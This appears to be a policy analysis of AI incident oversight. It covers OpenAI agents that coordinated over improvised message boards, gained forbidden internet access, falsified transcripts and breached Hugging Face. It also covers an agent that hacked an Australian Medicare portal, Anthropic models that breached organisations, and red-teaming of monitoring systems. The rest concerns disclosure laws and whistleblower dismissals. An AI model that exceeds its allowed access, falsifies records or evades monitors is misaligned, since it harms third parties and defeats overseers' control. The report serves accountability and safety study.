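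OpenAI and METR also seem to differ on whether the tampering worked. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' commands, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, which METR took to be the real record. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log, or if OpenAI meant attempts to rewrite a transcript afterwards, which METR never saw succeed. But OpenAI needs to give a clearer answer, because much of its plan relies on monitoring what agents do.

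The most important material that only OpenAI's report contains concerns earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.
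- On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal system at administrator level. They took it offline, made repairs and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

The events that led to the attack began the next day. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This was a safety-reporting failure, because some staff had seen the behaviour but the people with authority to act on it had not understood what it meant.

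OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. METR's mandate covered neither the missed signals nor OpenAI's handling of them. The outside researchers examined the agents in great detail, but the question of who knew what, and why they let the tests continue, was left to OpenAI.

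### Who controlled publication

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. It limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. Its feedback also led them to change the structure, emphasis and tone.

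At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful because it gives readers, who cannot see what was removed, the investigators' word on whether it matters.

METR admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

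One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse METR access next time. Another compared the inquiry to WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. The first objection has merit, particularly about future access. But the comparison is unfair to METR, because the public can read 91 pages of evidence, including an account of how incomplete the early data was and a finding about falsified transcripts that is in tension with OpenAI's own. OpenAI would probably have softened both if it had full control over the text.

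Still, the investigation was less independent than the investigators, because OpenAI kept its own conduct out of scope.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan of action has four parts: containment, monitoring, model training and incident response. In three of them, the measures are listed under the words "Changes made". The label overstates progress, because many entries describe tools that OpenAI "is developing" or a protocol that "will" do something.

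OpenAI reports that it began blocking ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed. It says it removed the shared software service that the agents had abused. In late August it was still narrowing its research systems' access to the internet. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR's team could not use the research model, but had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the company's own researchers could not either.

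OpenAI has reported several training pauses. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use of them with tools. The episode suggests that containment still had gaps a month after the plan came out. The evidence for the pauses is OpenAI's own account, since outsiders cannot easily see whether a company is training a model.

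OpenAI says it has extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing of its frontier models. It aims eventually to monitor every use of a model with access to tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI was still building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

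OpenAI claims that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is easier to show in hindsight, when the company knows what to look for. One LessWrong reader raised the harder problem that agents may coordinate in ways that aren't obvious from any single transcript, so staff could receive accurate alerts and still not understand what is happening.

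Monitoring has had the clearest outside test of all the remedies. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. Outsiders have therefore confirmed that the system exists, and their findings are more useful than an unqualified endorsement would have been, provided that OpenAI fixes the vulnerabilities and lets someone check the fixes.

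As of August, an incident-response protocol for escalating misbehaviour by AI systems, with named teams and clear authority to stop work, had only been promised. It is the remedy that most directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The August plan sets conditions for restarting models, such as restricted networks and monitoring, and says that the new protocol will clarify who approves a restart. But it does not require a safety case for a restart. An outside assessor would have found a safety case easier to challenge than a list of controls.

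### Anthropic's breaches and its August changes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a similar problem that summer. According to Anadolu Agency, it said on 30 July that two of its named models and an internal one had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

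Outsiders could check parts of this account. The three organisations could look for the intrusions in their own logs and compare the dates. Security researchers could look for traces of the package, because the model had put it on a public software registry. But outsiders could not check whether misconfiguration was the cause without the test settings and the transcripts. Nor could they tell when Anthropic's staff first learned of the April breach or whom the staff told, which are the most important facts for a study of oversight.

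In a 31 August post on changes to its alignment and security work, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Any outside firm involved in those evaluations would know whether they had stopped, but the training pause is as hard to verify as OpenAI's.

Between July and early November, METR published no inquiry into Anthropic's breaches like the one it had carried out at OpenAI, and the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of their cause. METR did examine Anthropic in other ways. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported new vulnerabilities in March, before the breaches began. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings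 and one on automated research.

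## Failures to warn the authorities and the redesign of escalation rules

The warnings before the Hugging Face attack did not get beyond OpenAI. In two other cases, the company was too late in passing on information that a public authority needed. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but did not call the police. The following February she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and the Australian government did not learn of the break-in until September.

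An escalation rule tells staff when to pass a danger to someone more senior or to someone outside the company. It works as a chain:

1. Detection: software or an employee notices something worrying.
2. Human review: a trained person reads the material and judges how serious it is.
3. Threshold: a written test separates the cases the company reports from those it handles itself.
4. Decision-maker: a named person applies the test, ideally someone who does not also answer for the company's public image.
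5. Outside contact: the company knows whom to call, and that person will recognise the call as urgent.
6. Record: someone writes down the decision, the reasons and any dissent, so that others can examine them later.

The chain fails if any link does. Excellent detection software helps nobody if the report goes to an inbox that no one is watching.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

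OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

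*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that members of the company's safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban, but the company decided against it. Detection and human review had therefore worked, at least for this account, and the decision not to warn the police came from the threshold for alerting them or from whoever applied it.

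On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed her second account, which the company discovered only after the authorities released her name.

Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones* who has read large parts of both accounts, asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second one. He told Vennavally-Rao that the company had declined to answer any of his questions. If the systems did not flag the second account, detection failed. If they did, OpenAI had another chance to call the police, and someone should explain how the flag was handled.

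The company also seems to have lacked a ready police contact. Castanet's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* sets out a timeline that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, gave reporters. OpenAI met provincial officials on 10 and 11 February about opening an office in the province, and raised no concerns at either meeting. The first took place shortly before police announced that there was an active shooter, so OpenAI's silence there proves little. The second came a couple of hours after police had named the shooter. On 12 February OpenAI asked Eby's staff how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. It might therefore also have had to find a contact first if it had decided to refer the account in June 2025.

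### "Credible and imminent"

OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. A threat can be credible without being imminent, because someone may seriously intend to kill without having chosen a day. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who judged the user's intentions perfectly could still have concluded, correctly, that nothing was about to happen. This kind of test is better suited to an emergency line than to identifying people who plan slowly.

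Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in April 2026. On 2 September, 30 more people who were at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed complaints there, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). They allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. OpenAI says it did not find credible and imminent planning. Both statements could be true if the investigators thought the threat was credible and the company thought it was not imminent.

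The new complaints go further and allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. According to them, the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and Altman ratified it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. Lehane is not a defendant.

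Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" to say that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. This denial is clear and would be easy to disprove if it were untrue. But Kwon is describing his own part of the company, and he does not say who made the decision. A dated record naming that person would settle the matter.

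### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter followed a meeting in Ottawa two days earlier that had left ministers "disappointed". It described one change already made and promised several others:

- OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria, so that a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company calls the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.
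- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to help in their own country or region.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today. She dated the new criteria to "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026).

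If the change came before February, OpenAI had a rule that would have covered this user but did not apply it to her because she was already banned. The letter does not mention rechecking accounts that staff had closed under the old criteria. Rechecking them would have taken a lot of work, but the company could have started with the cases in which its reviewers had wanted to call the police.

The changes improve the reporting threshold and the outside contact. They do not change who makes the decision, and the letter does not specify who has the final say or what a reviewer can do after being overruled. Eby called the commitments "cold comfort". He wanted a national minimum threshold for reporting because he did not trust companies to set their own, especially when they face no consequences for missing it. According to Global News, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to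 tell the police about troubling behaviour.

In early March, Eby and Solomon pressed Altman for an apology, as Castanet's *Should OpenAI apologize to Tumbler Ridge residents for not reporting mass shooter* (2026) reported. Altman later apologised to the community for not alerting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account.

### Whether anyone independent has examined the decision

No independent inquiry appears to have reported on the June 2025 decision, and OpenAI has published no outside review of it. The decision would suit such a review well because the question is narrow, there are few witnesses, and the documents should still exist.

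A coroner's inquest is the most likely source of public findings. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced one on 3 March 2026 but gave no date for it. The inquest will consider the role of AI. Baidwan said that it could look back years before the shooting and that anyone could see the evidence presented, according to Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting*. It had not begun by July, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. The RCMP's criminal investigation was also still open.

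An inquest in British Columbia may struggle to get evidence from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in March that she hoped the company would take part and share what it knew, which suggests that the province can't easily compel it to do so.

The civil cases could bring out more information, but they are moving slowly. On the day the 30 new complaints were filed, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the original seven, arguing that a court in British Columbia was the better place for them. Eby said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September the province also sued in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

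That claim is plausible but unproven. Police had dealt with the family before over mental health and firearms, and questions about those contacts are still unanswered. Knowing this history, officers might have taken a call from OpenAI very seriously, but their earlier contacts with the family did not prevent the shooting.

### The case against reporting more

OpenAI has a serious argument for caution in reporting users to the police. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, and nearly all of those who write about violence, including novelists and people who are frightened or angry, will never hurt anyone. Mondaq's *AI Reporter* (2025) recorded the privacy debate that began when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its reviewers might pass threats to the police. Within months of the disclosure, critics attacked the company for having reported too little.

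Because attackers are so rare, even a low error rate can produce far more wrong referrals than correct ones. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that reviewers look at 100,000 flagged accounts in a year and that 20 belong to people who will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold catches 5 of the 20 attackers and wrongly refers 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. A lower threshold catches 15 and wrongly refers 2%, or about 2,000 people.

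| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless users referred (of 99,980) | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| Referrals for each attacker found | 21 | 134 |

Using the lower threshold triples the number of attackers found and increases the number of harmless people reported about twentyfold. It adds about 190 false reports for each additional attacker found.

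Whether that is too many depends on what the reports lead to. Most people would accept 190 reports to prevent a school shooting if each led to a polite conversation. But armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis can do real harm, and in some countries a report to the police endangers the user whether or not the threat is real. Police who receive 134 reports for every real attacker may also stop reading them carefully. And people who expect ChatGPT to report them may stop mentioning violent thoughts, so the company would lose its chance to steer them towards help.

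This is a good argument against telling the police about every alarming conversation, but a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. Human reviewers had already read this account, OpenAI had thought it bad enough to ban, and some of the staff who knew the case wanted to call the police. Referring only such cases would produce far fewer false reports than the lower threshold in the table. O'Leary promised transparency about reports to law enforcement. OpenAI could publish how many accounts it bans for violence, how many its reviewers recommend referring and how many it refers, which would let outsiders judge whether the threshold is sensible.

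### The Medicare portal

Privacy concerns could not explain OpenAI's delay in Australia, because the danger came from its own system and the organization it needed to tell was the victim.

In June 2026 OpenAI set an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The dates, in Australian time, are these:

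- 19 June (18 June in the United States): the agent broke in.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- 11 September: the agency's security staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirmed the vulnerability, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
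- 19 September: the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI failed to detect the breach for up to 54 days, then took at least 29 more to disclose it. The delay in disclosure is harder to excuse, because by then the company knew which organisation its agent had broken into.

The Australian government was responsible for another nine days of delay, though OpenAI had made a quick response harder by writing to an address meant for tips from the public and describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". OpenAI did disclose in the email that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. Both sides treated the breach as a routine technical matter, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese,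 soon announced it at a press conference.

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The company now believed it was "better to inform even with partial information", he said, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

His explanation is believable. Companies often reason this way because an early notice may be wrong and lawyers dislike correcting themselves. But Services Australia did not need a full explanation to protect itself. It took the portal offline the day it confirmed the flaw, and could presumably have done so in August if it had received a three-sentence notice.

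OpenAI had acted much faster in the Hugging Face case, disclosing its agents' role a day after recognising it, possibly because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. When the victim does not know about a breach, only the developer can warn it, but the developer is also under the least pressure to do so.

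### New rules for disclosing incidents

OpenAI began changing its rules before Kwon testified. In early September, after a Reuters story about an earlier episode that the company called the "wiki incident", it conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

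Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that complex cases, including any that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timetable.

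The framework sets a deadline of about a week when an agent hides a small mistake from its user but none when an agent breaks into a government server, which is the wrong way round. It came out six days after OpenAI's email to Services Australia. On 18 September, an employee in the office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, read about the deadlines and asked whether they applied to the Medicare breach. Readers could reasonably have expected the framework to make that clear.

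Kwon's testimony partly filled the gap. He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which suggests that it is looking hard. But "immediately" could mean after the first alert, after the first human review or after an investigation ends, and OpenAI's August delay happened between the human review and the end of the investigation.

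Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report one "within a matter of days, or sooner". The public cannot yet check that timeline against Anthropic's record, because it does not know when the company's staff first detected the breaches disclosed in July.

### What the California and New York laws would have required

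Two American states have set legal deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred.

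The deadlines are short, but the definition of an incident is narrow. SB 53 covers four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

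A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only a few kinds of contribution, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The Tumbler Ridge account would not have qualified as a critical safety incident even if the law had been in force in June 2025. Describing violence to a chatbot involves neither theft of a model's weights nor loss of control over the model. The shooting itself fell below the threshold of 50 people. The 24-hour rule would not have applied either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

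The Medicare breach looks more like what the legislators had in mind, since an AI system hacked a government server without being told to. It would almost certainly have fallen outside the law as well. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got around Services Australia's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

New York's law would probably have led to the same result, because amendments in 2026 brought the RAISE Act's definitions largely into line with California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering the Medicare breach. It included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. To claim that the breach fell outside that definition, OpenAI would have had to argue that reading statistics files gave no such evidence.

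If the breach had counted and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, California's deadline would have been 27 August and New York's 15 August, both well before the email of 10 September. But the reports would have gone to officials in those states, and neither deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Because both deadlines start at discovery, they also would not have limited the time OpenAI took to find the breach. Such deadlines give companies no reason to look for breaches and may slightly discourage them from looking.

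Australia may adopt a law that fits the case better. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A law on cybersecurity incidents would still not cover a user like Van Rootselaar. Covering her would require something closer to the national threshold that Eby asked for, and Canada's legislators would have to decide how many false reports to accept.

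## Employee reporting channels and the investigation of safety staff

In June 2025 some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, but the company decided against it. An employee who disagrees with such a decision can drop the matter, raise it with someone more senior or tell someone outside the company. A reporting channel is a person or office officially responsible for receiving concerns, with the authority to get them investigated. Employees will use one only if they think it is safe, and in 2024 OpenAI gave its staff good reason to doubt that.

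### The 2024 exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement promising never to criticise it. He refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down once the press reported the story. That May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the agreement unless it bound both sides.

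OpenAI had announced its anonymous hotline only two months earlier, after WilmerHale's review. For a while, it invited staff to report problems in confidence while using its exit papers to threaten anyone who later described those problems in public. The two policies don't strictly conflict, since a company may want to hear complaints but keep them private. But an employee who saw both documents would probably pay more attention to the exit papers, because violating them could cost $2 million.

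In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and whistleblower laws gave them little help. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Two years later, OpenAI's dispute with three of its researchers centred on contact with independent organisations.

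Anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint against OpenAI with the SEC that summer. Five senators led by Brian Schatz then wrote to Altman to ask about employee agreements that might have discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. The letter, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published, set a deadline of 13 August.

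In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy. It describes the internal reporting channels, including the hotline, confirms that staff may go to government agencies, and forbids retaliation. At least as written, the policy was an improvement on the exit agreements.

### How a concern travels through a company

Most concerns go to a manager first. A manager understands the work and can often fix a problem the same day, but may also have a deadline that the concern threatens. Months before the Hugging Face attack, for example, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account, which comes from a letter by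 House Democrats citing *The New York Times*.

If the account is right, the people who received the warning had the authority to act on it, but they also had a deadline to meet. A good reporting channel therefore offers a second recipient who does not share the manager's deadline, such as a compliance officer or a committee of directors.

The recipient of a report then needs someone to investigate it. Human resources staff can look into a harassment complaint, but few of them could judge whether a company is monitoring a model adequately. That requires a technical investigator who has access to the logs and took no part in the decision being questioned.

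The company should tell the person who raised a concern that it has received the concern and, later, what the investigators concluded. Companies often say very little, to protect other employees' privacy or legal privilege. But an employee who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company examined the concern and rejected it or lost it, and may reasonably decide to tell an outsider.

Preventing retaliation is the hardest part, because an employer that punishes a critic will almost never give the criticism as its reason. A written ban is therefore hard to enforce, and some practical measures help more. The company can hide the reporter's identity from managers and keep the staff who investigate leaks separate from those who receive concerns. It can also require someone outside the reporter's chain of command to approve any dismissal or demotion that follows a report, after seeing the reasons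 in writing. An anonymous channel offers little anonymity if the security team can ask to read an employee's phone, which may hold messages to a lawyer, a regulator or the hotline.

### California's law and the federal bill

California's SB 53 sets deadlines for incident reports and protects AI whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

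Under SB 53, a developer may not use a rule or contract to stop these employees from reporting certain violations or dangers, or punish them for doing so. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

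Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, though they need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. These rules cover fairly well who receives a report and what feedback the person who made it gets, but they don't require an independent investigator.

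The law's most useful provision may be its burden of proof. An employee who sues must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden suits retaliation cases because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

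There is no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, and its definition of an "AI violation" includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This would partly address the complaint in the 2024 open letter, because a danger could count even if the company had broken no other law. Protected reports could go to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, among others, and a worker who suffers retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

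The bill has made little progress despite outside support. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's tracker showed no further action by June 2026. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

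### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had argued publicly and internally for a more cautious approach.

Much of their work concerned monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged developers to preserve monitorability, with Wang among the co-authors. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new architectures that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such architectures. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel and helped write a similar proposal.

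Greenblatt worked on the METR and Redwood inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for it. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR might not get enough access. Wang co-led OpenAI's safety case programme and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up.

The fullest account of what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

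OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically after a chosen time. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

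### What the company and the researchers say

OpenAI first said that the three fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

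The researchers say that OpenAI never gave them a written explanation either. They have described what they heard in person, and OpenAI has commented on parts of it:

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and the policies were still being worked out | Signal was not approved, but using it was not the only reason |
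| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to end it, and opened a sensitive email by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI's comment on Wang is puzzling. If the access was acceptable, OpenAI may object to what she did with it, but she says she reported the mistake within minutes and didn't share the email. OpenAI may be referring to some other conduct.

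All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak presumably means without permission, since his job was to help outsiders study confidential transcripts. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI's published statements do not accuse any of the three of being The Information's source.

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety and security decisions, and to two other bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It makes three recommendations:

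- OpenAI should keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access.
- It should avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor.
- It should publicly support open discussion of safety, inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations.

The letter does not ask for the researchers' jobs back or for an inquiry into their dismissal, which made it easier to agree with. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with its recommendations. The AI commentator Zvi said OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He suggested that an early test would be whether the company writes clear rules for working with outsiders.

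OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to the text in Financial Express. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said it would still forgive good-faith mistakes. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private and saw no use in a public exchange.

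This reply came from management, and none of the three bodies that received the letter appears to have answered it publicly or announced a review. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

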